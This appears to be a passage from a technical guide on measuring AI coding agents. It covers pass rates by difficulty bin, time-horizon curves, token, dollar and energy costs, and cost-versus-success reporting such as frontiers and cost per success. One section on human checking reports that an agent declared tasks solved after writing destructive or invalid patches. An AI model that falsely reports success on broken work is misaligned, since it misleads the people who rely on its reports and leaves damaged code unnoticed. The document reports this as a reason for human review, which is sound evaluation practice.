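Mean cost is also a weighted sum over bins, with the cost per run in place of the pass rate. No pass rate can exceed 100%, so a bin with 5% of the tasks can move the overall pass rate by at most five points. Cost per run has no such limit, and a hard task can easily cost 40 times as much as an easy one because token use grows faster than the number of turns.

In the following invented example, a developer makes an agent cheaper by having it give up sooner on hard tasks.

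| Bin | Tasks | Passes before | Passes after | Cost per run before | Cost per run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 320 | 288 | 288 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Medium | 60 | 36 | 36 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Hard | 20 | 6 | 0 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| All | 400 | 330 (82.5%) | 324 (81.0%) | $0.37 | $0.27 |

The developer could truthfully report that the change cut costs by 27% and lowered the pass rate by 1.5 points. Easy tasks supplied 87% of the passes before the change, so the overall pass rate mostly reflects performance on them. The entire saving comes from the hard tasks, which make up 5% of the benchmark and accounted for 54% of the original cost. The agent now spends half as much on them but solves none.

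The percentage change in mean cost is the average of the percentage changes within the bins, weighted by each bin's share of the original bill. Averaging the percentage saving over tasks instead would give 2.5% here, because 95% of the tasks save nothing. The 27% is the right figure for someone who pays the bill for this mix of tasks, but a reader who sees it beside the overall pass rate may wrongly assume that a typical task got 27% cheaper with almost no drop in pass rate.

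Pass rate and cost per run in each bin, along with the number of tasks, are enough to expose the problem.

### Tasks that every agent passes or fails

Tasks that two agents both always pass, or both always fail, add nothing to the difference between their pass rates. If such tasks make up 60% of a benchmark, a ten-point gap on the remaining tasks becomes a four-point gap overall. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect when the tasks are too easy to separate the agents and a floor effect when they are too hard.

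A low pass rate on the hardest tasks can hide how much worse a cheaper agent is. If the original agent passes 2% of those tasks, the cheaper version can lose at most two percentage points, however much worse it is. Finding no loss in the hardest bin therefore doesn't show that the cheaper version is as good. Evaluators should report both agents' pass rates in each bin, since the difference alone doesn't show how far the original's pass rate could have fallen.

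Ceilings are now a practical problem for the strongest models. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model still failed occasionally, but METR could not establish an upper bound with these tasks and concluded that it would need to build more hard ones. Another option is to limit the resources a run may use. In its note on capability measures, METR quotes the UK AI Security Institute, which found that without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high to calculate how long a task its agents could manage. With a cap, however, the evaluator measures what an agent can do within that budget.

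Tasks that both agents always pass or always fail can still be used to compare their costs. The comparison is cleanest when both always pass, because the buyer gets a correct result either way. When both always fail, the costs show how much each agent spends before it stops, and a cheaper agent that gives up early is better on those tasks. The Terminal-Bench maintainers remove tasks that every recent model solves, which keeps the pass rate informative but also removes the evidence of what routine work costs.

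### A curve instead of bins

Bins treat tasks of 59 and 61 minutes as different if the cut point is at an hour, and tasks of 61 minutes and three hours as the same. The alternative is to fit a smooth curve of success against difficulty. METR's curve gives the probability that an agent passes a task that takes a person time *t*:

*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

The fit estimates two numbers for each agent, *h* and *β*. The agent's 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length *t* at which its predicted probability of success is one half. The slope *β* determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The curve is the logistic curve of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

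METR found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one for 50%. If the factor is five, the slope is about 0.86, and an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would pass 77% of half-hour tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, but the 50% is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of passing each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people a similar amount of time can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for the model.

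A curve needs only two estimates per agent, rather than one for each of five bins, and tasks of every length help determine both of the curve's estimates. But using a curve means assuming its shape. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that can bend but never fall. The flexible curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one.

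Their version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better on all 12 measures they used. It also moved some models' horizons outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals, mostly for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. If their version is right, raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian checked the curves against plain pass rates in bins that each covered a fourfold range of human time, which anyone who fits a curve can also do. The flat stretch is visible in those pass rates without any model.

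Like an average, a time horizon can hide better results on short tasks that offset worse results on long ones. A second agent with the same two-hour horizon but a slope of 1.5 passes 89% of half-hour tasks but only 11% of eight-hour ones, less than half as many as the first agent. The 50% horizon alone doesn't show this difference, so a report should also give the slope or the 80% horizon.

Some versions of the method rule out such a crossing by giving all models the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian do this, following an earlier METR research note, because a shared slope predicts held-out results better than separate slopes do. That is reasonable for tracking progress over years, but it is the wrong choice for testing whether a cheaper agent has lost ground on hard tasks, because the curves cannot cross.

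### Time horizons in late 2026

METR's original study estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3 and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) moved to a new task suite in January, it re-estimated 14 models, and the new horizons generally stayed within the old confidence intervals. By May, the new suite also had too few long tasks to measure the best models, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This is the same problem as a nearly empty top bin, but it is easier to miss because a fitted curve continues smoothly into a region with hardly any tasks.

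METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added tasks with much longer estimated human times and some open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

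The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. An error that affects every agent's horizon equally matters little when an evaluator compares two agents on the same tasks, but it matters a good deal to a company that takes a two-hour horizon to mean an agent will complete the company's own two-hour jobs.

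### Reweighting to a user's own tasks

A benchmark's designers choose its mix of easy and hard tasks, and few users face the same mix. Tasks also need not count equally in the average. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so 16 tasks from one family together count as much as four unrelated ones. Nguyen and Fithian point out that choosing weights means choosing which population of tasks the average should describe.

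A user can replace the benchmark's bin shares with their own in the weighted sum. For the two Workspace-Bench agents, the result depends heavily on those shares.

| Easy, medium and hard tasks | Codex with Kimi-2.5 | Codex with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 14%, 53%, 33% (benchmark, published totals) | 46.9% | 47.7% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 38.1% | 45.0% |

The agents that look equal on the benchmark differ by eight points for a user with mostly easy tasks and by seven points in the other direction for a user with mostly hard ones. On SWE-bench Science, GPT-5.6-sol would overtake Claude Opus 5 only for someone whose work is at least half engineering tasks, if the rest is mixed as in the benchmark. In the invented example of the agent that gives up early, a user whose tasks are half hard would lose 15 points of pass rate instead of 1.5. Cost per run should be reweighted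 with the same task shares as pass rate.

Users can estimate what share of their own work falls in each difficulty bin by rating a sample of perhaps 100 past tasks with the benchmark's reference measure. This is impractical if the measure is a solve rate across dozens of agents, which a company won't have for its private bug reports, but the company can roughly estimate how long a person would take. Those times are comparable with the benchmark's only if the people timed know the code about equally well. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict. A fix that takes a company's own developer 30 minutes may therefore belong with the benchmark's tasks of two and a half to nine hours.

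Reweighting also assumes that the user's hard tasks are hard for the same reasons as the benchmark's, which a shared bin label doesn't guarantee. It magnifies the uncertainty of any bin with few tasks and a large weight. If a bin is empty, there is no pass rate to reweight, and the user has to run the agents on some of their own hard tasks.

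## Measuring cost in tokens, money and energy

The cost per run in each bin can be measured in tokens, money or energy, and the choice can change which of two agents appears to cost less. For example, Cho and colleagues ran two systems, HyperAgent and BOAD, on SWE-bench Verified. In both, a main agent hands parts of the job to sub-agents, which are further instances of the model with their own conversations. With the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, HyperAgent passed 69.8% of the tasks and BOAD 71.8%. Their average use per run was as follows.

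| | Uncached input | Cached input | Output | All tokens | GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgent | 0.21 million | 1.35 million | 35,400 | 1.59 million | 122 kJ |
| BOAD | 0.21 million | 3.07 million | 24,300 | 3.30 million | 89 kJ |

BOAD used twice as many tokens, but HyperAgent used 37% more energy.

### Tokens

Cached input makes up 85% of HyperAgent's tokens and 93% of BOAD's, so their totals mostly measure rereading, which has the lowest price and energy use per token. Comparing totals across companies is even less reliable, because each company's models split text into tokens differently and the same file can have a different token count for each.

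Logging every category separately solves the first problem, but the logs themselves can mislead. Vartziotis and colleagues found three errors waiting for anyone who simply adds up the records that Claude Code keeps:

- The program writes a separate record for each block of a reply and repeats the whole reply's token counts in each one. Adding up all the records gives 2.1 billion tokens instead of 0.99 billion, and it inflates output more than cached input.
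- When the engineer resumed an old session, the new log began with a copy of the old one. Counting the copies would have added 28%.
- When the agent gave a job to a sub-agent, the main log recorded only the sub-agent's last call. Over 106 such jobs it showed 6.0 million tokens, while the sub-agents' own logs showed 59.8 million.

The last error matters most in comparisons, since it makes a system that delegates its work look cheaper than one that doesn't. A quick test is to compare the log's totals with the provider's bill for the same runs.

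### Money

Bai and colleagues priced Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs separately for uncached input, cache writes, cache reads and output. Output costs the most per token because the model generates it one token at a time. But cache reads were the largest part of the bill at every stage of a run because there were so many of them.

If a provider charges $3 per million tokens for uncached input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output, with no extra charge for cache writes, uncached input would cost $0.63 per run for both HyperAgent and BOAD. Cached input would add $0.41 for HyperAgent and $0.92 for BOAD, and output would add $0.53 for HyperAgent and $0.36 for BOAD. The totals are $1.57 for HyperAgent and $1.92 for BOAD, so BOAD would cost 22% more per run even though it uses less energy.

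Most of that result depends on the discount for cached input. Without the discount, BOAD would cost $10.20 and HyperAgent $5.21. If the provider cut the cached price below about $0.10, HyperAgent would become more expensive than BOAD, even with both agents unchanged.

Whether an agent gets the discount depends partly on things outside its control. Anthropic's price for writing to the cache depends on how long the company stores the text, and Bai and colleagues assumed the five-minute rate. If an agent waits more than five minutes for a test suite to finish, the provider may have to process the whole conversation again, at ten times the cached price in the example above. Artificial Analysis also warns that the share of input read from the cache can vary a good deal between providers.

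Many models reason in writing before they answer, and providers generally charge for this text as output even if they show the user only a summary. An evaluator who counts only the visible text will therefore underestimate the cost. Open models give an idea of how much text reasoning can add. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.8-27B wrote 10,506 tokens per problem on 90 competition mathematics problems with extended reasoning switched on, compared with 5,991 without it.

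Published dollar figures often rest on guesses about prices and caching. Koc and colleagues calculated costs for ShellBench by applying list prices from two dates in November and December 2026 to the recorded tokens. They priced one model at the rates of a related model, and another at the rates of a service they had not used to run it. They had to guess which input came from the cache, and one scaffold recorded no token counts for two models. Such errors are unlikely to account for the nearly sixfold gap in cost between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but they could easily reverse a gap of 20%. The figures also leave out grading, infrastructure and any retries missing from the logs.

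Artificial Analysis uses current prices, which suits a buyer but means that an agent's listed cost can fall without any change in the agent. Many users pay for a subscription instead and never see these prices. Publishing the token counts in every category alongside the dollar figure lets anyone recalculate the cost at next year's prices or a company's negotiated rates.

### Energy, call by call

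According to *AgentStop* (2026), most agent benchmarks don't measure energy directly and use token counts or delays as a substitute. Cho and colleagues measured it on the GPU, the chip that runs the model. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs keep a running total of the energy they have used, much like a household electricity meter. The procedure has four steps:

1. Read the counter when a call to the model starts.
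2. Read it again when the call ends, and take the difference.
3. Multiply the GPU's idle power by the length of the call, and subtract the result.
4. Add up the calls in the run.

If the counter rises by 5,000 joules during an eight-second call and the idle power is 150 watts, the call used 5,000 − 150 × 8 = 3,800 joules. This method works only if the GPU handles one call at a time, because the counter can't divide the energy among overlapping calls.

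Cho and colleagues then used linear regression to estimate how much each kind of token adds to a call's energy. For Qwen3.6-27B on a B200, a recent NVIDIA GPU, they fitted this equation to 179,011 calls:

*E* = *α* + 34*u* + 2*c* + 3,512*o*

Here *E* is the energy of a call in millijoules, *u*, *c* and *o* are its numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens, and *α* is a fixed amount of energy per call. The equation explains 99.2% of the variation in energy between calls. An output token takes about 100 times as much energy as an uncached input token and about 1,700 times as much as a cached one. The model can process a long input in parallel, but it has to go through its parameters again for each token it writes.

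Multiplying these coefficients by the token counts shows why HyperAgent used more energy (the cached coefficient is 2.04 before rounding).

| | HyperAgent | BOAD |
|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 7.1 kJ | 7.1 kJ |
| Cached input | 2.8 kJ | 6.3 kJ |
| Output | 124.3 kJ | 85.3 kJ |
| Sum | 134.2 kJ | 98.7 kJ |
| Measured | 121.8 kJ | 89.0 kJ |

BOAD's additional 1.7 million cached tokens used 3.5 kJ. HyperAgent's additional 11,100 output tokens used 39 kJ, which is more than the entire energy difference between the two.

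The sums are about 10% higher than the measured values because they leave out *α*, which Cho and colleagues do not publish. If their token counts and regression cover the same runs, *α* is about −77 joules per call. No call can use a negative amount of energy, so the straight line is only an approximation. The error is similar for both systems and doesn't affect the comparison.

Input can still add to energy use if caching fails. Cho and colleagues also tested replacing all but the five latest tool results with a short placeholder, a common way to save tokens. With this change, HyperAgent's output fell slightly, to 34,000 tokens per run, but its energy use rose from 122 to 136 kJ. BOAD's energy use rose from 89 to 123 kJ, and its additional output explains only about 7 kJ of the increase. Broken caching is probably the larger cause, though Cho and colleagues blame the extra output. Changing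 old text in a conversation invalidates the stored computation for everything after it, so the model has to process all of that later text again. A shift of about 0.85 million input tokens per run from cached to uncached would explain the rest of BOAD's increase.

The energy coefficients are also specific to one model on one chip. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, an output token took 967 millijoules on an A100 and 660 on the newer B200. The energy for an uncached input token fell proportionally much more, from 30.5 to 6.4 millijoules. An evaluator who uses coefficients from other hardware can therefore get both the total energy and the ratio of input to output energy wrong.

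### What the GPU counter leaves out

While an agent's tools run, the GPU is mostly idle and the CPU, the computer's general-purpose processor, does the work. Cho and colleagues leave out the CPU and everything that happens between calls. In *SWEnergy*, Tripathy, Harshit and Vaidhyanathan (2025) measured both chips over entire runs and subtracted their idle power. They tested four scaffolds with two small models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, three times each, for a total of 1,200 runs on one workstation.

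When the scaffold AutoCodeRover ran with the model Gemma-3 4B, the CPU and the GPU each used 108 kJ per run, so measuring only the GPU would have missed half of the energy. That omission can also distort comparisons between scaffolds. With the model Qwen-3 1.7B, SWE-Agent used 3.4 times as much GPU energy as OpenHands, but only 1.9 times as much energy when the CPU is included.

The same study shows again that tokens and money predict energy poorly. With Gemma, AutoCodeRover used fewer tokens than Mini SWE Agent (405,000 against 548,000) and would have cost about a third as much at the provider's prices, but it used nine times the energy. Its runs lasted 27 minutes, compared with three for Mini SWE Agent. Across all runs, energy was closely correlated with running time (0.89) and output tokens (0.88).

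Only one of the eight combinations passed any tasks, and it passed about two of the 50, so these figures come mostly from failed attempts. Small models also put less load on the GPU, so the CPU's share is probably lower for the larger models most people use.

Luo and colleagues measured the power use of a whole server, including its fans and power supplies, while Qwen3.8-27B worked on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The GPUs drew 56% of the power, the CPUs 24%, and memory, fans, power conversion and other parts 20%. The server used an average of 2,989 kJ per task. Cho and colleagues reported 57 kJ for a single agent with a model of the same size on the same benchmark, a 52-fold difference.

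Measuring the entire server accounts for a factor of 1.8 in the gap. The energy per output token that Luo and colleagues report implies about 51,000 output tokens per task, 3.3 times as many as in the other study. These two differences leave a factor of nearly nine. Luo and colleagues also used different GPUs, stored the model's parameters at higher precision, did not subtract idle power and counted the time the GPUs spent waiting for tools. Both results can be correct, but the methods differ too much for the results to appear in the same table.

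Counting or subtracting idle power can by itself change a result considerably. Tripathy and colleagues report 216 kJ for AutoCodeRover's 27-minute runs with Gemma, after subtracting idle power that comes to another 88 kJ. Someone who keeps a machine on only to run agents should include the idle energy. If the machine would be on anyway, subtracting the idle energy gives the additional energy the agents use.

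The CPU's share of energy use also depends on whether idle power is counted. *ProgRouter* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, treats CPU, memory and network energy as negligible, which looks wrong given the 44% that Luo and colleagues found outside the GPUs. However, the CPUs in Luo's study drew between 333 and 342 watts whether the server was running a coding agent or answering chat requests, so the agent's work may have added little. Tripathy and colleagues found a large CPU share even after subtracting idle power, so researchers can't assume that CPU energy is negligible without measuring it.

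Data centres also use energy for cooling and distributing power. Vartziotis and colleagues assume this adds 20% to what the servers use, and cite an industry survey with an average of 56%. This overhead is the same for all agents in one building, so it changes the totals but not the ranking. Using different hardware may change both the totals and the ranking. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) measured agents on three hardware platforms and found that the effect of the hardware depended strongly on how the agent was set up.

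### Shared servers

Commercial providers batch requests, meaning they process many customers' requests together. The GPU can then read the model's parameters once to generate a token for every request in the batch. On the server that Luo and colleagues tested, each output token took about 29,800 millijoules of energy when the model solved one mathematics problem at a time, and 920 millijoules when the server received 16 chat requests per second.

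Batching could reverse the ranking of HyperAgent and BOAD. If the energy per output token fell by a factor of 11 and the other coefficients stayed the same, the two would use equal amounts of energy, and any further fall would make BOAD use more. Luo and colleagues measured a reduction by a factor of 32, but it would probably be smaller for agents, because their conversations are long and the GPU still has to read each conversation's stored context separately. Cho and colleagues' result is solid for someone who runs one agent at a time on their own GPU. For customers of a busy provider, it is uncertain which system uses less energy.

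### Closed models

Customers of a closed model can see token counts, prices and response times. They usually don't know the model's size, the chips it runs on or how many requests share those chips, so they can only estimate its energy use.

Energy estimates for the same usage can differ by a factor of about 25. Vartziotis and colleagues applied two methods to ten weeks of Claude Code use they had logged. EcoLogits, an existing tool that bases its GPU estimate on output tokens alone, gave 10 kWh. Their own method gave 248 kWh, with a range from 105 to 585 depending on the assumed size of the models. Their method also counts the energy needed to read the cached conversation each time the model writes a token, which makes up about 90% of the estimate. Nobody has checked either method against a meter for conversations this long.

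The measurements from Cho and colleagues suggest that cached text accounts for much less of the energy, about 6% in BOAD's case. But their calls reread only about 20,000 tokens on average, while a typical call in the engineer's sessions reread 153,000. Vartziotis and colleagues timed three open models and found that each output token takes longer as the conversation grows, so cached text must have some effect. They say their figures are at or towards the high end of what is plausible. The true value is probably between the two estimates, but that range is very wide.

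Providers' energy figures describe chatbot prompts, so they don't settle how much energy an agent uses. Vartziotis and colleagues cite medians of 0.24 to 0.31 watt-hours per prompt, from a 2025 paper by Google and a 2026 paper in the journal *Joule*. One BOAD run with a fairly small open model used 89 kJ, or 25 watt-hours, on the GPU alone, about 100 times the lower median. The median call in the engineer's sessions used as much energy as three or four chatbot prompts according to EcoLogits, or 60 to 77 according to the other method. Multiplying a company's figure per prompt by the number of calls an agent makes could therefore greatly underestimate the agent's energy use.

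For a closed model, it is most useful to publish the token count in each category and an energy range that covers both kinds of estimate. If the ranking of two agents changes within that range, the evaluator can't say which uses less energy. Running both agents with an open model on a machine whose energy use is measured gives a firmer answer, but only for that model.

### Elapsed time and human checking

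A slow agent keeps its user waiting, and on a private machine it also uses more idle energy. Artificial Analysis counts only the time the agent is running, excluding the time to set up the environment or grade the result. This makes the comparison between agents fair, but users also have to wait for the set-up.

Elapsed time depends heavily on the machine. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) cites an experiment in which going from two CPU cores to eight cut the delay on one set of tasks by a factor of 13. A provider's speed can also change with demand, so evaluators should run the agents they compare on identical machines at about the same time.

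Someone also has to check the agent's work, and this can cost more than the run. On ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol saved $0.91 per run compared with GPT-6 Astra. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, taking 55 seconds longer to check each of Sol's results would cancel that saving.

Reviewers still have to check an agent's work when it reports success. Tripathy and colleagues describe runs in which Mini SWE Agent declared a task solved after producing a destructive or invalid patch, such as one that replaced a 2,000-line file with a single invalid line. Artificial Analysis does not include supervision in its cost figures. An evaluator could include it by timing reviewers on a sample of passed and failed runs from each agent.

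### What a cost figure must state

Another evaluator can reproduce or recalculate a cost figure if the report gives:

- the mean number of uncached input, cache-write, cached input and output tokens per run, with hidden reasoning, sub-agents and retries included
- the exact versions of the model and scaffold, the provider and the effort setting
- the price of each token category, the date of the prices, and whether cache hits come from logs or guesses
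- for energy, the hardware, the numerical precision, the parts measured, the treatment of idle power and the number of requests running at once
- what elapsed time includes, and on what machine
- the number of runs, how many have missing logs, and whether failed runs count

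## Ways to report success and cost together

Evaluators need to report cost alongside the pass rate, whether in separate columns, on a chart, or combined into a single number. Each format relies on an assumption about what a solved task is worth or what the user does after a failure, and it misleads readers when that assumption is wrong.

### Two columns

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) gives results for four coding agents (A to D below) on 300 tasks. The last column is the cost per run divided by the pass rate.

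| Agent | Pass rate | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76.67% | $0.520 | $0.679 |
| B | 74.33% | $0.554 | $0.745 |
| C | 72.67% | $0.365 | $0.502 |
| D | 65.67% | $0.102 | $0.156 |

When a report gives only the pass rate and the cost per run, readers have to judge how much a higher pass rate is worth. Agent A's pass rate is 11 percentage points higher than D's, but A costs five times as much, which only some users would find worthwhile. Reporting both numbers keeps all the information, but it misleads when a leaderboard sorts by one of them and readers take the order as the overall ranking. For example, B comes second by pass rate, but nobody has a reason to choose it because A passes more tasks for less money.

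### The frontier and its hull

The cost–success frontier excludes agents like B. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent matches or beats it on both pass rate and cost while beating it on at least one. To find the frontier, an evaluator sorts the agents from cheapest to most expensive and keeps each one with a higher pass rate than every cheaper agent. In this example, D, C and A are on the frontier.

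The frontier assumes only that people prefer more successes and lower costs, so drawing it doesn't require setting a price on a success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends drawing the frontier first and then applying a user's own limits, such as a minimum pass rate or a maximum cost per task. A user who needs a pass rate of at least 70% would drop D, leaving C as the cheapest agent.

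*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al.) uses a stricter version, the convex hull of the frontier, because a user can always choose between two agents at random. Someone who sends a share *q* of tasks to A and the rest to D pays an average of 0.520*q* + 0.102(1 − *q*) dollars per run and can expect a pass rate of 76.67*q* + 65.67(1 − *q*) percent. On a chart of pass rate against cost, these mixtures form the straight line between A and D. An agent below the line is not worth using, because some mixture passes more tasks for the same money.

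Agent C is only just on the hull. A mixture with the same cost per run as C, $0.365, sends 63% of tasks to A and passes 72.59% of all tasks, compared with C's 72.67%. If C had solved one fewer task out of 300, it would still have been on the frontier but not on the hull.

The hull suits users with many tasks, because someone with a single bug to fix gets either A or D, not the average of the two. Users who can tell roughly which tasks are hard will usually do better by sending those tasks to the stronger agent than by choosing between the agents at random.

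For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues drew hulls for nine models on nine benchmarks, using 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They added a point at zero cost and zero success because a user can always decline to use an agent. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on it in seven. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier.

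The result depends on the unit of cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens, but in only one when they counted dollars, because it cost $15 per million input tokens and GPT-5 cost $1.25. Price cuts also move the dollar frontier, and OpenAI had cut the price of its o3 model by 80% since releasing it.

Frontiers for newer models also have few points. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared 21 combinations of scaffold and model on 350 coding tasks. Only three were on the frontier, and all three used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. This model usually produced more output than the other two models, but its price for cached input was low.

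A frontier misleads readers who treat it as a list of good and bad agents. It excludes an agent that costs a cent too much just as it excludes one that costs five times too much, and chance can easily decide which of two similar agents is on it.

### Cost per success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, derive cost per success from a user who reruns the agent until it passes. Suppose each run at a task costs *c* on average and passes with probability *r*, whatever happened before. The user pays for one run and, with probability 1 − *r*, is back at the start. The expected total cost *E* is therefore

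*E* = *c* + (1 − *r*)*E*, which gives *E* = *c*/*r*.

An agent that costs an average of $1 per run and passes a quarter of the time costs an average of $4 per success. This holds even if failed runs cost more than successful ones, as long as the $1 average includes both.

The derivation also assumes that checking a result is free and always correct, since otherwise the user doesn't know when to stop retrying. If each check costs *k*, the formula becomes (*c* + *k*)/*r*, which can reverse a ranking. With free checks, D costs less than a quarter as much per success as A, but A becomes cheaper once a check costs more than $2.39, or less than two and a half minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour.

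Erol and colleagues show how much the measure can be distorted by treating answer-checking as free. They told a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to pick random answers to the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond. By their measure, it produced correct answers for $0.00021 each, while the best real model cost $8.07. Random guesses cost almost nothing and are right a quarter of the time, but they are useless to anyone who doesn't already have the answers.

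#### Ratio of totals or mean of ratios

An evaluator can average cost per pass over a benchmark's tasks in two ways. The ratio of totals divides the cost of all runs by the number of passes. The mean of ratios divides each task's cost per run by its pass rate, then averages the results. Suppose an agent costs $1 per run and passes one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The ratio of totals is $2/1.0 = $2.00, and the mean of ratios is ($1.11 + $10)/2 = $5.56. If the agent never passes the second task, the ratio of totals rises only to $2.22, but the mean of ratios is infinite.

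The ratio of totals is what a user pays per solved task after trying every task equally often, and it needs no assumption about retries. The mean of ratios is the average cost of retrying each task until it is solved, so Erol and colleagues' derivation supports only the mean of ratios. Papers that report cost per success for a whole benchmark often cite this derivation but give the ratio of totals.

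Erol and colleagues avoid infinite values by charging the price of a human expert when a model never solves a problem or would cost more than the expert. They ran each model eight times on each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the two methods give opposite rankings.

| Model | Pass rate | Cost per run | Ratio of totals | Mean of ratios, with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
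| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5% | $0.00022 | $0.002 | $15.33 |
| o3-mini | 77.1% | $0.02 | $0.03 | $2.03 |

Nearly all of the last column is the expert's pay. The numbers fit a price of $20 per problem if Llama never solved 23 of the 30 problems and o3-mini never solved three. When Erol and colleagues switched to Indian pay rates, o3-mini's figure fell to $0.49, although its answers were the same. Eight runs are also too few to establish that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 5% chance of success on each run fails all eight about two times out of three.

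How models rank on cost can also depend on how success is defined. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of its business tasks. GPT-5.6-sol had the lowest cost per successful run, at $0.127, and GPT-6 Astra came eighth. Dividing the same spending by the number of tasks solved in all 20 runs put Astra second and GPT-5.6-sol third.

### Extra cost per extra success, and value minus cost

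Suppose agent X passes 60% of its runs at $0.90 each, and agent Y passes 50% at $0.60. Y is cheaper per success, at $1.20 against $1.50. But a user who replaces Y with X pays $0.30 more per run and gets 0.1 more successes, so each extra success costs $3:

(*c*ₓ − *c*ᵧ)/(*p*ₓ − *p*ᵧ) = 0.30/0.10 = $3

If a solved task is worth more than $3, X is the better buy. Comparing net value gives the same answer directly. If a solved task is worth *V*, the average net value of a run is *Vp* − *c*.

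| Value of a solved task | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.30 | $0.40 |
| $3 | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| $10 | $5.10 | $4.40 |

Y's lower cost per success helps someone who has more tasks than they can afford to run. With $900 and an unlimited supply of similar tasks, Y solves 750 and X solves 600. The lower cost per success doesn't help someone who has a fixed list of tasks and runs each one once.

It can also help someone who can check results for free and retry. Running Y a second time on the tasks it failed raises its average cost to $0.90 per task, the same as X. If the runs were independent, Y would pass 75% of tasks. Real failures are concentrated on hard tasks, so second tries do worse than that. In the ShellBench results, an agent that had just failed a task would pass it on the next try only about 19% of the time. At that rate, Y would pass 59.5% of tasks for $0.90 each, almost matching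 X's pass rate.

An agent's average cost per success can be far below the cost of each extra success it achieves over a cheaper agent. On *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of 75 healthcare tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 38 tasks for $136.15 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 43 for $353.89. Opus 5.5 cost $8.23 per success on average, but its five extra successes cost $43.55 each. The gap is proportionally larger for agents A and D, where an extra success costs $3.80 and D's average is $0.16.

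The hull shows all of these measures if it includes the option of using no agent. The first agent on it always has the lowest cost per success, and each later step shows the cost of an extra success. An agent that is not on the hull is not the best choice at any value of a solved task. *SWE Atlas* (2026) tested agents on answering questions about code and writing tests, and three models formed the frontier. Gemini 3 Flash passed about 15% of runs at $0.35 a run, GPT-5.3 Codex 35% at $1.15 and GPT-5.4 40% at $1.90. If a solved task is worth less than about $2.30, none of them is worth running. Above that, Gemini 3 Flash is the best choice up to $4, GPT-5.3 Codex from $4 to $15, and GPT-5.4 above $15.

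METR describes a variant in units of the score: the score a free agent would need to be as useful as the actual agent at its actual cost. If each success is worth the same amount, *V*, this is *p* − *c*/*V*. If a solved task is worth $10, X is as useful as a free agent with a pass rate of 51%, and Y as a free agent with 44%.

Extra cost per extra success becomes unstable when two pass rates are close. If the true gap between X and Y could be from five to 15 points, an extra success costs between $2 and $6, and if the gap could be zero, there is no upper limit. A negative ratio is also ambiguous, because it can mean that an agent is cheaper and better or that it is more expensive and worse. Value minus cost has neither problem, but the evaluator needs a figure for *V*. Most evaluators don't have one, so it is best to publish the *V* at which the choice of agent changes and let users compare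 it with their own.

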